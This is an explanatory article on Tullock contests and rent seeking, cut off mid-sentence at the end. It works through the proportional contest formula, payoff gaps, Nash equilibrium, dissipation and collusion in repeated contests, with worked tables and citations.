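# How Tullock contests reward effort in proportion, and when small differences in effort produce large payoff gaps

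## The contest and its rules

A Tullock contest is a game in which rivals exert effort to compete for a prize of fixed value. Each rival's chance of winning the prize, or share of it, equals their share of the total effort. Contestants cannot recover their effort, whether they win or lose. The game is named after the American economist Gordon Tullock, who set it out in 1980. Economists use it to model lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns, research races and sport, where more effort improves a contestant's chances but does not guarantee a win.

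Suppose a government will issue a single licence to import some good, and the licence is worth 100 to either of two firms. Firm A spends 30 on lobbying and firm B spends 20. Each firm's chance of getting the licence equals its share of total spending, so A has a 60 per cent chance and B has a 40 per cent chance. Both firms pay for their lobbying whether or not they get the licence.

### Rent seeking and the lottery of 1980

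The licence gives its holder what economists call a rent. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* uses the textbook definition, which is what a producer receives beyond the minimum it would have accepted to produce. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, define a rent more loosely as a privileged benefit and name government as its main source. Rent seeking is the use of time and money to obtain such a benefit. The lobbying in the example helps decide which firm imports the good but doesn't increase the amount imported, and the lobbyists could have been doing something useful.

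For a long time economists left that cost out of their estimates. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and economists counted the value of those lost purchases as the damage. They treated the extra profit from the remaining customers as a transfer, since the owner gained what those customers lost. By this method, monopoly seemed to do little harm. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States, 0.07 per cent and 0.01 per cent of national product. His first article on the subject, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008), opens with such figures and with the economist Robert Mundell's warning that unless somebody re-examined the tools behind them, someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

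Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that the profits of firms sheltered from competition look small because these firms grow slack and their costs run high. Tullock thought this unlikely, because owners who keep the profits gain from cutting costs whether or not they face competition. His own explanation was that the firm had already spent money to gain its position. For example, a firm in a fiercely competitive trade might be able to drive out all its rivals by investing $99, and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. If it makes the investment, proper accounts show a profit of $1, because the other $99 went into building a barrier to competition. Where the barrier is a tariff or a licence, the firm spends the money on persuading a government.

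The title includes theft because the same argument applies to it. A theft itself only transfers wealth, but thieves compete with one another for other people's money, as Hillman and Long explain, and the time and resources they put into planning are used up before any of them succeeds.

Three journals turned the article down. Two thought it was wrong, and the third replied, in a letter signed by George Stigler, that its ideas were already well known. The *Western Economic Journal* published it, and as far as Tullock knew, nobody responded. Anne Krueger introduced the name "rent-seeking" seven years later, while writing about import restrictions in India and Turkey. Tullock assumed she had never seen his article.

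Early work on rent seeking assumed that rivals would spend the full value of a rent to win it. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, find this premise in Tullock's 1967 article, in Krueger and in a 1975 paper by Richard Posner. The assumption is convenient because lobbying is hard to observe, and if rivals always spend the full value of the rent, its size measures the waste. The $99 example gives the assumption little support, because only one firm in it makes a choice, and that firm knows for certain what its money will buy. When several rivals spend at the same time and none is sure of the prize, predicting their spending requires working out what each of them would do.

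According to Lockard and Tullock's *Efficient Rent-Seeking* (2001), Tullock stumbled on a paradox in the competition for rents, asked a former research assistant, William Hunter, to work out some examples, and gave a seminar on the results. In the paper that followed, *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001), Tullock begins by doubting that rent seekers use up the entire rent. "Unfortunately, this is not necessarily true", he writes, because average cost and marginal cost need not be the same. The title misleads many readers, who take "efficient" as praise. Charles Rowley, introducing Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004), uses "efficient rent seeking" for the case in which the rivals' spending exactly equals the rent, and describes the paper as an attempt to define when that happens and when they spend less or more.

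The model is a lottery in which people may buy as many tickets as they like. In *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), a set of exercises for readers who had found Tullock's arithmetic unclear, two identical players called Alan and Bob buy A and B tickets. Every ticket is equally likely to win, so Alan's chance is A/(A + B). The lottery is a game because the value of Alan's tickets depends on how many Bob buys. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, note that ordinary charity raffles follow the same rule, including one in Norwich where the tickets are numbered rubber ducks and the first to float past the finishing line wins.

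### The formula

Write x for firm A's effort, y for firm B's effort and V for the value of the prize. So long as at least one firm spends something,

A's chance or share = x / (x + y)

B's chance or share = y / (x + y)

With n contestants, whose efforts are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the rule for contestant i is

i's chance or share = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

If a third firm joined the two in the example and spent 50, total effort would double to 100. A's chance would fall from 60 to 30 per cent and B's from 40 to 20 per cent, even though neither had changed its spending.

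A contest success function is any rule that turns efforts into chances of winning or shares of the prize. Tullock's general version raises each effort to a power r before taking the ratio, and the formula above is the case r = 1.

When nobody spends anything, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the game needs a separate tie rule. Corchón's *The theory of contests* uses the standard one, which gives each of n contestants 1/n. This rule is a convention. A government could instead keep the licence if no firm lobbied for it, and the formula would still hold whenever at least one firm spent something.

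A contestant's payoff is the chance or share multiplied by the prize, minus effort:

A's payoff = V × x / (x + y) − x

B's payoff = V × y / (x + y) − y

In the example, after paying for effort, A's payoff is 60 − 30 = 30 and B's is 40 − 20 = 20, so the payoff gap between them is 10. These formulas measure effort in the same money as the prize, so each unit of effort costs one unit of money. Corchón's survey also allows costs that rise faster than effort, as they might for someone working longer and longer hours.

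The words "chance or share" cover two different games. In a lottery contest, such as the one for the single licence, one contestant takes the whole prize and the formula gives each contestant's odds of winning. In a share contest, the contestants divide the prize and the formula determines each one's portion. If the government had 100 small import permits to hand out, each worth 1, firm A would receive 60 and firm B 40. Corchón points out that the same number can also represent a compromise, as when two lobbies with opposite aims push a policy along a scale from 0 to 1 and the formula determines where it settles.

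### Expected payoff, best reply and Nash equilibrium

In a lottery contest, firm A either wins the licence and ends up 70 ahead or loses and ends up 30 behind, so it never collects 60. Its expected payoff is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 30 = 30, the same as the payoff formula gives. The basic model assumes that every contestant is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about this average and not about how widely the results vary around it. Under that assumption, deciding how much to spend is the same problem in a lottery contest as in a share contest.

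A best reply is the effort that gives a contestant the highest expected payoff, given the others' efforts. If firm B spends 20, firm A's expected payoff is 23.3 when it spends 10, 30 when it spends 20, 30.6 when it spends 25, 30 when it spends 30, and 26.7 when it spends 40. A's best reply is just under 25, so in the example A has spent somewhat too much.

The reason lies in Tullock's initial distinction between average and marginal cost. Firm A paid 30 for 60 percentage points of chance, an average of 0.50 a point. To get from 60 to 61 per cent, it would have to raise its spending to about 31.28, so the next point costs 1.28. With a prize worth 100, that point is worth only 1. A firm that wants to maximize its profit stops buying points when the next one costs more than it is worth, even if its expected winnings are still well above its total spending. Rivals can therefore leave part of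 a rent unspent without any of them being lazy or ill-informed.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no contestant could do better by changing only their own effort. Efforts of 30 and 20 are not an equilibrium, because A would gain a little by cutting back. Corchón traces the idea, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, back to Antoine Augustin Cournot's work of 1838. Sometimes no set of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. Each contestant then draws an effort from a range with certain probabilities, and none could raise their average payoff by choosing differently. An equilibrium need not be fair or good for the group, and two firms can be in equilibrium while both wish that neither had started lobbying.

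The best level of effort can also depend on whether the contestants choose at the same time. In the standard contest they do, so each has to take the other's effort as given. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* instead considers how many tickets each player should buy if the other player would see the purchase and then respond to it, which is the problem a first mover faces.

Even without solving for an equilibrium, the definition implies that total effort in a Nash equilibrium can't exceed the prize on average. A contestant can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so nobody's expected payoff in equilibrium is below zero. The payoffs add up to the prize minus total effort, so that difference can't be below zero on average either. Hillman and Long accordingly hold that contestants who spend more than the rent is worth must be acting on emotion or some kind of irrationality. Lockard and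 Tullock, however, wrote that in equilibrium the contestants' total investment might come to much less than the prize "or much more". The second possibility can't hold on average if equilibrium means Nash equilibrium. Economists use the term "dissipation" for total effort as a fraction of the prize's value. In the example it is 50 out of 100, or one half.

### Beside a piece rate and an all-pay auction

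The table compares the contest with two more familiar ways of rewarding effort, a piece rate and an all-pay auction, for efforts of 30 and 20. A piece rate pays a fixed amount per unit of effort, as when a farm pays its pickers by the basket. An all-pay auction gives the whole prize to the highest bidder, and everyone pays what they bid. The piece rate is 2 per unit, so the total paid out is 100 in every column.

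| | Piece rate of 2 | Tullock contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to A (effort 30) | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Reward to B (effort 20) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A's payoff | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| B's payoff | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Payoff gap | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| A's payoff if B raises its effort to 45 | 30 | 10 | −30 |

For the Tullock contest the table shows expected rewards and payoffs, or certain ones if the firms divide the prize.

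At these efforts, the piece rate and the contest give the same payoffs. They differ in the last row. Under the piece rate, B's extra effort doesn't affect A's reward, and the payer pays 150 instead of 100. In the contest, the payer pays 100 regardless of effort, so B's extra effort reduces A's reward. The contest is like a piece rate of V / (x + y) per unit, which is 2 when total effort is 50 and falls to 1.33 when total effort is 75. Each contestant's own effort also lowers the rate, so when total effort is 50, A's thirty-first unit would earn it only 0.78, while a true piece rate would pay 2.

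People confuse the Tullock contest with the all-pay auction, which also has a fixed prize and unrecoverable spending. The Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101* describes a classroom game it calls a "Tullock lottery", in which students put bids for $100 into envelopes, the teacher keeps all the money, and the highest bidder takes the prize. By the definitions used here, that game is an all-pay auction, because the highest bid wins for certain. A student who bids $30 against a rival's $31 is sure to lose, whereas in a true Tullock lottery the same student would have a 49 per cent chance of winning.

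## What "proportional to effort" means, and when a small difference matters

In the basic Tullock contest, where r = 1, a contestant's reward is proportional to their share of the total effort. This doesn't mean that each unit of effort earns a fixed amount, or that doubling effort doubles the reward. If firm A spends 30 on lobbying and firm B spends 20, A gets 60 of a prize worth 100. If A then doubles its spending to 60 and B stays at 20, A's reward rises only to 75. Doubling it to 120 would be impossible, because the whole prize is worth 100.

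### One rate for everyone, but not a fixed one

Each unit of effort earns the same reward, V / (x + y), no matter who exerts it, and this reward falls as total effort rises. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025), in *Tullock Contests in the Wild*, describe this as a sale in which contestants buy pieces of the prize at a common price. The price of the whole prize equals their total effort, which is 50 in the example.

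A market works the same way if its customers always spend the same total, as Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) point out in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*. Suppose a town spends 100 a day on strawberries. If the growers bring 50 baskets, each basket sells for 2, and if they bring 80, each sells for 1.25. A grower's revenue is proportional to their share of the day's supply, but no grower can count on a particular price.

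Because all units earn the same, a contestant gains nothing by entering under several names. If firm A set up two companies and had each spend 15, each would collect 30, for the same total of 60 as before. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden think this is one reason the rule suits systems such as Bitcoin, where nobody can check whether several participants are the same person. Bitcoin miners compete for newly issued coins, and each miner's chance of winning the next batch is proportional to their computing power.

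Outsiders are also unaffected when two contestants shift effort between themselves. Suppose three firms spend 30, 20 and 50. If the first raises its effort to 40 and the second cuts its effort to 10, the third still has half the total effort and half the chance of winning. Under a rule that squared each effort first, the third firm's chance would drop from 66 to 60 per cent, although its own effort had not changed. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, considers rules that give each contestant a score and divide the prize in proportion to the scores. Yu proves that, with three or more contestants, these rules protect outsiders in this way only if every unit of effort adds the same amount to the score, whoever spends it.

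### Why doubling effort does not double the reward

Suppose A raises its effort from x to x + h while B stays at y. A's share of the prize goes up by

(x + h) / (x + h + y) − x / (x + y) = hy / [(x + y)(x + y + h)]

Dividing by h gives the increase per unit of extra effort. As h shrinks towards zero, and with the prize worth V, this becomes A's marginal return, the reward from a very small addition to its effort:

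A's marginal return = V × y / (x + y)²

A's own effort x appears only in the denominator, so the marginal return falls as A spends more. If B spends 20 and the prize is 100, A's marginal return is 5 when A has spent nothing, 2.22 at 10, 1.25 at 20, 0.80 at 30 and 0.56 at 40. Corchón derives a more general version for many contestants, with the rivals' combined effort in place of y.

The formula is easier to understand as a product of two familiar quantities:

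A's marginal return = [V / (x + y)] × [y / (x + y)]

The first factor is the rate that every unit earns, and the second is B's share of the total effort. At efforts of 30 and 20, the rate is 2 and B's share is 0.4, so A's marginal return is 0.80. A's new unit earns 2 like the others, but that 2 is taken from what the existing units were earning. A owns 60 per cent of those units, so 1.20 comes from A's own earnings and only 0.80 from B's. For the same reason, the smaller contestant gains more from a little extra effort. B's marginal return is 2 × 0.6, or 1.20.

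If a contestant with share s doubles their effort while everyone else's stays the same, their share rises to 2s / (1 + s). A share of 60 per cent becomes 75, a share of 50 becomes 66.7, and a share of 1 becomes 1.98, which is almost double. A Bitcoin miner with a ten-thousandth of the network's computing power can therefore treat the contest as a piece rate with little error, as long as the other miners don't change what they do. A firm that does half of its industry's lobbying can't, because doubling its effort would raise its share by only a third.

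These diminishing returns start with the first unit of effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, finds that early units of effort each add more than the last only when the exponent is above 1.

### Ratios count and absolute differences do not

Efforts of 1 and 2 divide a prize of 100 into 33.3 and 66.7. Efforts of 100 and 200 divide it in exactly the same way. If every contestant multiplies their effort by the same number λ, that number cancels:

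λx / (λx + λy) = x / (x + y)

Economists call this scale invariance, or homogeneity of degree zero. Corchón explains that a contestant's chance shouldn't depend on the units used to measure effort, such as hours or minutes, or dollars or euros. He adds that the meaning is less clear when effort stands for attention or the quality of work.

The argument from units is weak by itself, because a rule based on the difference between two budgets can also give the same answers in any unit. Such a rule must contain a constant that converts dollars into chances, and anyone who switches from dollars to cents can divide that constant by 100. Scale invariance is the stronger claim that if two firms both spend a hundred times as much real money, their chances of winning stay the same.

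Hirshleifer compares the Tullock formula with a rule based on the difference in effort. The table gives A's chance of winning under each, using 0.04 for the constant in Hirshleifer's rule, one of the values he uses.

| Efforts of A and B | Tullock contest, r = 1 | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| 101 and 100 | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| 200 and 100 | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Under the difference rule, a one-unit lead is worth the same whether the rival has spent 1 or 100. In the Tullock contest, it's worth a lot if the rival has spent 1 but almost nothing if the rival has spent 100.

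Hirshleifer thinks the right rule depends on the conflict. He expects ratios to matter when two armies meet on open ground with full information, and differences to matter when the losing side has places to hide and the winner gets tired. He also argues that an army in battle gains enormously from having slightly more troops than the enemy instead of slightly fewer. The Tullock contest with r = 1 has no such jump. If B's effort is 100 and A's goes from 99 to 101, A's chance of winning rises from 49.7 to 50.2 per cent.

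A free head start also breaks scale invariance. In Yu's example, three contestants exert 2, 1 and 0 units of effort, and each receives one extra unit. The first then has three of the six units and a 1/2 chance of winning. If all three double their efforts, the first has five of the nine units and a 5/9 chance, because the extra units don't double and so make up a smaller share of the total.

### The payoff gap

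Scale invariance applies to rewards but not to payoffs, because each contestant's effort is subtracted from their reward. Efforts of 2 and 1 give A and B payoffs of 64.7 and 32.3. Efforts of 100 and 50 earn them the same rewards but leave them with losses of 33.3 and 16.7.

To find the payoff gap, subtract B's payoff from A's:

Payoff gap = [V × x / (x + y) − x] − [V × y / (x + y) − y]

= V × (x − y) / (x + y) − (x − y)

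= (x − y) × (V / (x + y) − 1)

The first factor, x − y, is how many more units A has spent than B. Each unit earns V / (x + y) and costs 1, so the gap is A's extra units multiplied by the profit on each. At efforts of 30 and 20, A has spent 10 more units than B, each unit earns 2 and costs 1, and the gap is 10. *Imitative learning in Tullock contests* (Sano, 2006) gives a more general formula for the gap, which covers other exponents and larger groups and reduces to this one when r = 1 and there are two contestants.

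Fallucchi and colleagues rearrange the payoff itself in a way that makes the same point. Leaving out the money their players start with, which is the same for everyone and so has no effect on the gap, they get

A's payoff = [x / (x + y)] × (V − total effort)

The contestants in effect deduct everyone's costs from the prize and divide what remains in proportion to effort. In the example, 50 remains, so A gets 30 and B gets 20. If total effort exceeds the prize, they divide the loss in the same proportions.

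With more than two contestants, the gap between any two of them is still the difference in their efforts times the profit on a unit, but that profit now depends on the total effort of all contestants. If A spends 2 and B spends 1 with nobody else in the contest, A finishes 32.3 ahead. If a third contestant spends 47 while A and B spend the same as before, each unit earns only 2, and A finishes just 1 ahead of B.

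The next table keeps A exactly one unit ahead of B and varies the total, again for a prize of 100. Figures are rounded.

| Efforts of A and B | Total effort | Earned per unit | A's payoff | B's payoff | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 33.3 | 64.7 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 38.0 | 19.0 |
| 13 and 12 | 25 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 3.0 |
| 26 and 25 | 51 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
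| 50.5 and 49.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 63 and 62 | 125 | 0.8 | −12.6 | −12.4 | −0.2 |

One extra unit of effort gives A a payoff lead of 32.3 in the first row and about 1 in the fourth. When total effort reaches 100, each unit earns exactly what it costs, so everyone's payoff is zero regardless of who spent more. Beyond 100, every unit loses money, and A does worse than B because it bought more units.

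In a lottery contest these payoffs are averages, and the winner of any single draw still finishes about 100 ahead of the loser.

### Getting ahead of a rival and earning more

A contestant can widen the payoff gap while lowering its own payoff. Suppose both firms spend 25, so that each has a payoff of 25. If A now spends 26, its own payoff falls to 24.98 and B's to 24.02. A has given up 0.02 to get 0.96 ahead. A firm would spend the extra 1 if it wanted to beat its rival, but not if it cared only about its own profit.

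Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, works out how much effort contestants make when each cares only about how far their payoff exceeds the average of their rivals' payoffs. When r = 1, their total effort equals the whole prize, however many contestants there are. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 50 and has a payoff of zero. Neither changes their effort, because doing so would leave them behind their rival. If one contestant went up to 51, total effort would exceed the prize, and the bigger spender would do worse. If that contestant went down to 49 instead, total effort would be below the prize, and the smaller spender would do worse. Leininger describes the extra spending as spiteful in the biologist's sense, because it lowers the rival's payoff more than the spender's.

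Sano shows that even contestants who aren't spiteful spend the whole prize in the long run if they copy whoever earned the most last time, apart from an occasional random experiment. As long as total effort is below the prize, the highest earner is the highest spender, so copying pushes effort up.

Fallucchi and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in the laboratory. Groups of three students divided a prize of 1,000 points 60 times, in proportion to what each member spent. At the Nash equilibrium, each student would spend about 222 points. If one student spent 300 instead, that student's payoff would fall from 111 to 103, but the other two would drop to 76 each, leaving the big spender in first place. Over the last 30 rounds, groups whose members saw only their own earnings spent an average of 657 points in total, close to the equilibrium total of 667. Groups whose members also saw their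 rivals' spending and earnings spent an average of 794, about a fifth more than at equilibrium.

Imitation explains only part of that. The researchers found that the best reply to the rivals' last choices had a much stronger influence on how students changed their spending from round to round than the top earner's choice did, though the top earner's influence was statistically significant. Spending also stayed well below the 1,000 points that pure copying would produce.

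### When a small difference makes a large gap

Dividing the payoff gap by the difference in effort gives the size of the lead that each extra unit buys:

Payoff gap / (x − y) = V / (x + y) − 1

The right-hand side depends only on the ratio of total effort to the prize. The payoff gap is more than k times the difference in effort when total effort is below V / (k + 1). For a prize of 100, the gap is larger than the difference in effort when total effort is below 50, and more than ten times as large when total effort is below about 9.1. So at r = 1, a small difference in effort produces a large payoff gap if and only if total effort is small relative to the prize.

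"Small" here has to mean small compared with the prize. At efforts of 2 and 1, A's lead is only 1 per cent of the prize, but A has spent twice as much as B. In the proportional contest, a small percentage difference in effort never produces a large difference in payoff. If A spends 10 per cent more than B, the shares are 52.4 and 47.6 per cent at every scale, and the payoff gap stays below 4.8 however little they both spend. The gap is 3.8 at efforts of 11 and 10, and 4.7 at 1.1 and 1. If A spends only 1 per cent more than B, the gap is always below 0.5.

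The large gaps at the top of the table are also hard to sustain. At efforts of 2 and 1, one more unit would cost either player 1 but add 8.3 to A's reward or 16.7 to B's.

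## Equal division at small investments, and why spending rises from there

Two contestants who spend the same amount divide the prize equally, whatever the amount. If both spend x competing for a prize of V, each receives V × x / (x + x) = V/2 and has a payoff of V/2 − x. With a prize of 100, each receives 50, so each contestant's payoff is 49 if both spend 1, 25 if both spend 25, and 0 if both spend 50.

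Payoffs add up to the prize minus total effort, so the contestants jointly do best when they spend next to nothing. *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018) therefore treats zero spending as the cooperative outcome for two rivals. If both spend exactly zero, the tie rule determines the outcome, but token efforts achieve nearly the same result without it. For example, two firms that want the same import licence could each send the ministry a one-page letter and accept even odds.

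### What each firm gains by spending more

When both firms spend x competing for a prize V, the marginal return to either firm is V × x / (2x)² = V / (4x). With a prize of 100, that is 25 when both spend 1, 5 when both spend 5, and 1 when both spend 25. Each unit of effort costs 1, so when both spend less than 25, either firm gains by spending a little more, and the gain is larger the less they both spend.

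Firm A should keep adding effort until its marginal return has fallen to 1:

V × y / (x + y)² = 1

x + y = √(Vy)

A's best reply: x = √(Vy) − y

The formula applies when B spends something, but less than V. If B spends V or more, A does best to stay out. Putting the best reply back into A's payoff gives (√V − √y)², the most A can earn against an effort of y. For a prize of 100:

| B's effort | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
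|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best reply | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| A's payoff | 81 | 64 | 49 | 36 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A's best reply is small when B spends very little, because a few units already win most of the prize and more would be wasted. It is also small when B spends a great deal, because each unit then earns so little that few are worth buying. The best reply peaks in between, at 25, a quarter of the prize. Whatever B spends, A earns more by spending 25 than by spending any larger amount, because A's payoff falls steadily once its spending passes the best reply.

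Suppose the firms agree to spend 1 each, but A spends 9. A then accounts for nine of the ten units spent, so its payoff rises from 49 to 81, while B's falls from 49 to 9. B's best reply to 9 is 21, and A's best reply to 21 is 24.8.

| Move | A's effort | B's effort | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 1 | 49 | 49 | 2 |
| A replies | 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
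| B replies | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 30 |
| A replies | 24.8 | 21 | 29.3 | 24.8 | 45.8 |
| B replies | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 49.8 |
| Equilibrium | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Every move in the table raises the payoff of the firm that makes it. By the end, each firm again has half the prize, but their combined spending has risen from 2 to 50.

In the standard contest the firms choose once and at the same time, so they don't make these moves one after another. But a manager can reason through the same steps before choosing. A manager who expects the rival to spend 1 will plan to spend 9, and one who expects the rival to spend 9 for that reason will plan to spend 21. The same steps reduce spending when it starts high. If both firms start at 49, the best reply is 21, then 24.8, and then almost exactly 25.

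### The equilibrium, and why there is only one

In a Nash equilibrium both firms' marginal returns, V × y / (x + y)² and V × x / (x + y)², must equal 1, so x = y. Substituting y = x into the best reply gives 2x = √(Vx), so x = V/4. Each firm's payoff is also V/4, and dissipation is one half.

For n contestants, the marginal return is V times the others' combined effort, divided by the square of total effort. If everyone spends x, setting this equal to 1 gives

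V × (n − 1)x / (nx)² = 1

Effort of each contestant = V(n − 1) / n²

Total effort = V(n − 1) / n

Payoff of each contestant = V / n²

Dissipation is therefore (n − 1)/n. The table shows the results for a prize of 100, alongside what each contestant would receive if the prize were divided equally and no one spent anything.

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Payoff of each | Share of a free division |
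|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

As contestants join, each one puts in less effort, but total effort rises. This is because each contestant has a smaller share, so less of what an extra unit of effort earns comes out of the contestant's own share. The old assumption that rivals spend the full value of a rent is close to true when many equal contestants compete, but it overstates the spending of two equal rivals by a factor of two.

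Szidarovszky and Okuguchi (1997), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games*, prove that a broad class of contests has exactly one equilibrium in fixed efforts, so there is no second one in which everybody spends a token amount. They also prove that nobody in this equilibrium expects a loss. Each contestant can have a different rule for turning effort into lottery tickets, which they call a production function for lotteries. Yamazaki, in *On the Unique Existence of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, lists the usual conditions on these rules: no effort yields no tickets, more effort always yields more tickets, and an extra unit never yields more tickets than the unit before it. Szidarovszky and Okuguchi's results hold under conditions like these.

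In the proportional contest, where each unit of effort buys one ticket, all contestants spend the same amount. Everyone who spends anything must have a marginal return of 1, and that return depends only on total effort and the others' combined effort. Since total effort is the same for everyone, the others' combined effort must be too, and so must each contestant's own effort. Nobody stays out, because total effort is below V and a newcomer's first unit would earn more than it costs.

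### How it differs from a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each firm can invest only 1 or 25. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B spends 1 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
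| A spends 1 | 49, 49 | 2.8, 71.2 |
| A spends 25 | 71.2, 2.8 | 25, 25 |

Brookins and colleagues class both the contest and the prisoner's dilemma as social dilemmas, but they list differences that appear once contestants can choose any effort. A contestant's best effort depends on what the rival spends, whereas defecting is the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the other player does. Against a rival who spends 1, an effort of 9 earns 81 and an effort of 25 earns 71.2. Against a rival who spends 64, an effort of 16 earns 4 and an effort of 25 earns 3.1. Still, any effort above 25 is a mistake whatever the rival spends.

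Mutual defection is also the worst outcome for a pair in a prisoner's dilemma, but two players in the contest can do worse than the equilibrium if they each spend more than 25, as people in laboratory contests often do.

Firms in a contest can also agree on any level of spending and breach an agreement by any amount. Firms that can't trust each other to spend only 1 each might still manage to keep to 15, which would give each a payoff of 35 instead of 25.

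### When a cheap division can last

An outside limit on spending can preserve an equal division at low spending, even if the firms don't trust each other. In Yamazaki's model, each contestant has a budget. Suppose neither of our firms can spend more than 5. The best reply to 5 is 17.4, so each firm spends the full 5. Each has a payoff of 45, which is 20 more than in the equilibrium without a limit, so both firms would gain from a cap on lobbying that bound them both.

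Without a cap, the contestants need a reason to keep an agreement, and the prospect of future contests can give them one. Suppose the same n contestants meet round after round, and each promises to spend almost nothing as long as everybody else does the same. If anyone breaks the promise, they all spend the equilibrium amount in every later round. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. The threat is credible because no contestant can do better than to spend the equilibrium amount when the others are spending it.

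A contestant who breaks the promise can outspend the others' token efforts with a small investment and take nearly the whole prize, V, instead of V/n. The one-time gain is about V(n − 1)/n. In each later round, the contestant receives V/n² instead of V/n, a loss of V(n − 1)/n².

How much the later losses matter depends on patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a contestant puts on a payoff one round away. It can also stand for the chance that another round will take place. The next round counts for δ, the one after it for δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The promise holds if

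[V(n − 1)/n²] × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ V(n − 1)/n

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ n

δ ≥ n/(n + 1)

Brookins and Jindapon (2024) derive the same threshold in *Collusion in Large Contests*. It is 2/3 for two contestants, 4/5 for four and 10/11 for ten. If δ is the chance of another round, the threshold means that n contestants must expect at least n more rounds on average.

Contestants need less patience to keep a less ambitious agreement. The next table is for two contestants and a prize of 100. The third column gives a contestant's payoff in the round when they make the most profitable breach.

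| Agreed effort | Payoff from keeping the agreement | Payoff from breaking it | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50 | Almost 100 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 46 | 64 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 41 | 49 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 0.18 |

As the agreed effort approaches 25, the required patience falls to zero. Brookins and Jindapon conclude that contestants who care about the future at all can sustain some saving, although it may be small. But they must be able to see total spending after each round, and lobbyists often can't.

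The threshold for a nearly free division is high because a contestant who breaks the agreement can win almost the whole prize with a tiny effort. Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, reduce this advantage by adding a fixed amount to everyone's effort to represent luck. Suppose the amount is 1 for each of two contestants, and the prize is 100. If neither spends anything, they still have even odds, but a contestant who breaks the agreement now does best by spending 8. The threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.57. For a prize of 10,000 it is 0.66, because luck worth one unit of effort hardly matters with a prize that large. In the plain proportional contest, the threshold doesn't depend on the prize.

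Tullock suspected in 1988 that repetition might make contests more wasteful. Shaffer and Shogren (2008), in *Repeated Contests*, argue the opposite. They summarise the contestants' conduct in a number λ, which says how far each expects every rival to follow when they raise their own effort by one unit. At r = 1, each contestant's effort is

V(n − 1)(1 − λ) / n²

When λ is 0, this is the ordinary equilibrium. When λ is 1, everyone expects rivals to match any increase in full, so nobody gains by spending and effort falls to zero. A negative λ would raise effort, so the formula alone doesn't settle the argument with Tullock. Shaffer and Shogren also rely on repeated play, which lets contestants punish one another and should make them more cooperative.

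Experiments give some support to the idea that people spend less when they expect to keep competing with the same opponent. Brookins and colleagues had 240 people compete in pairs for a prize of 120, with an equilibrium effort of 30. After each round, the pair continued with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.8. A grim trigger could sustain free division only at 0.8. In the opening rounds of lottery contests, people spent an average of 43 when the chance of continuing was 0.5 and 32 when it was 0.8. The 2018 version of the paper found little reliable difference after accounting for experience. The published version, *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), concludes that a longer horizon lowers spending, though the effect weakens as people gain experience.

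It also finds that people spend less when the end is uncertain than when they know the number of rounds, as theory predicts. In a known last round, holding back can't keep later spending low, so everyone should spend the equilibrium amount. Holding back in the round before then can't lower spending in the last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Brookins and Jindapon ran a similar experiment with groups of four, where the equilibrium effort was 22.5. People spent about 11 less when the chance of another round was 0.8 than when it was 0.5. Even so, the fitted trend in the 0.8 groups fell from about 39 to about 24, which is close to the equilibrium and far from free division. The prospect of future rounds seems to have reduced overspending more than it produced collusion.

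### Contestants who want to finish ahead

So far each contestant has cared only about their own payoff. The same method shows why two contestants who care only about the payoff gap spend the whole prize, as Leininger found. A now chooses x to maximise

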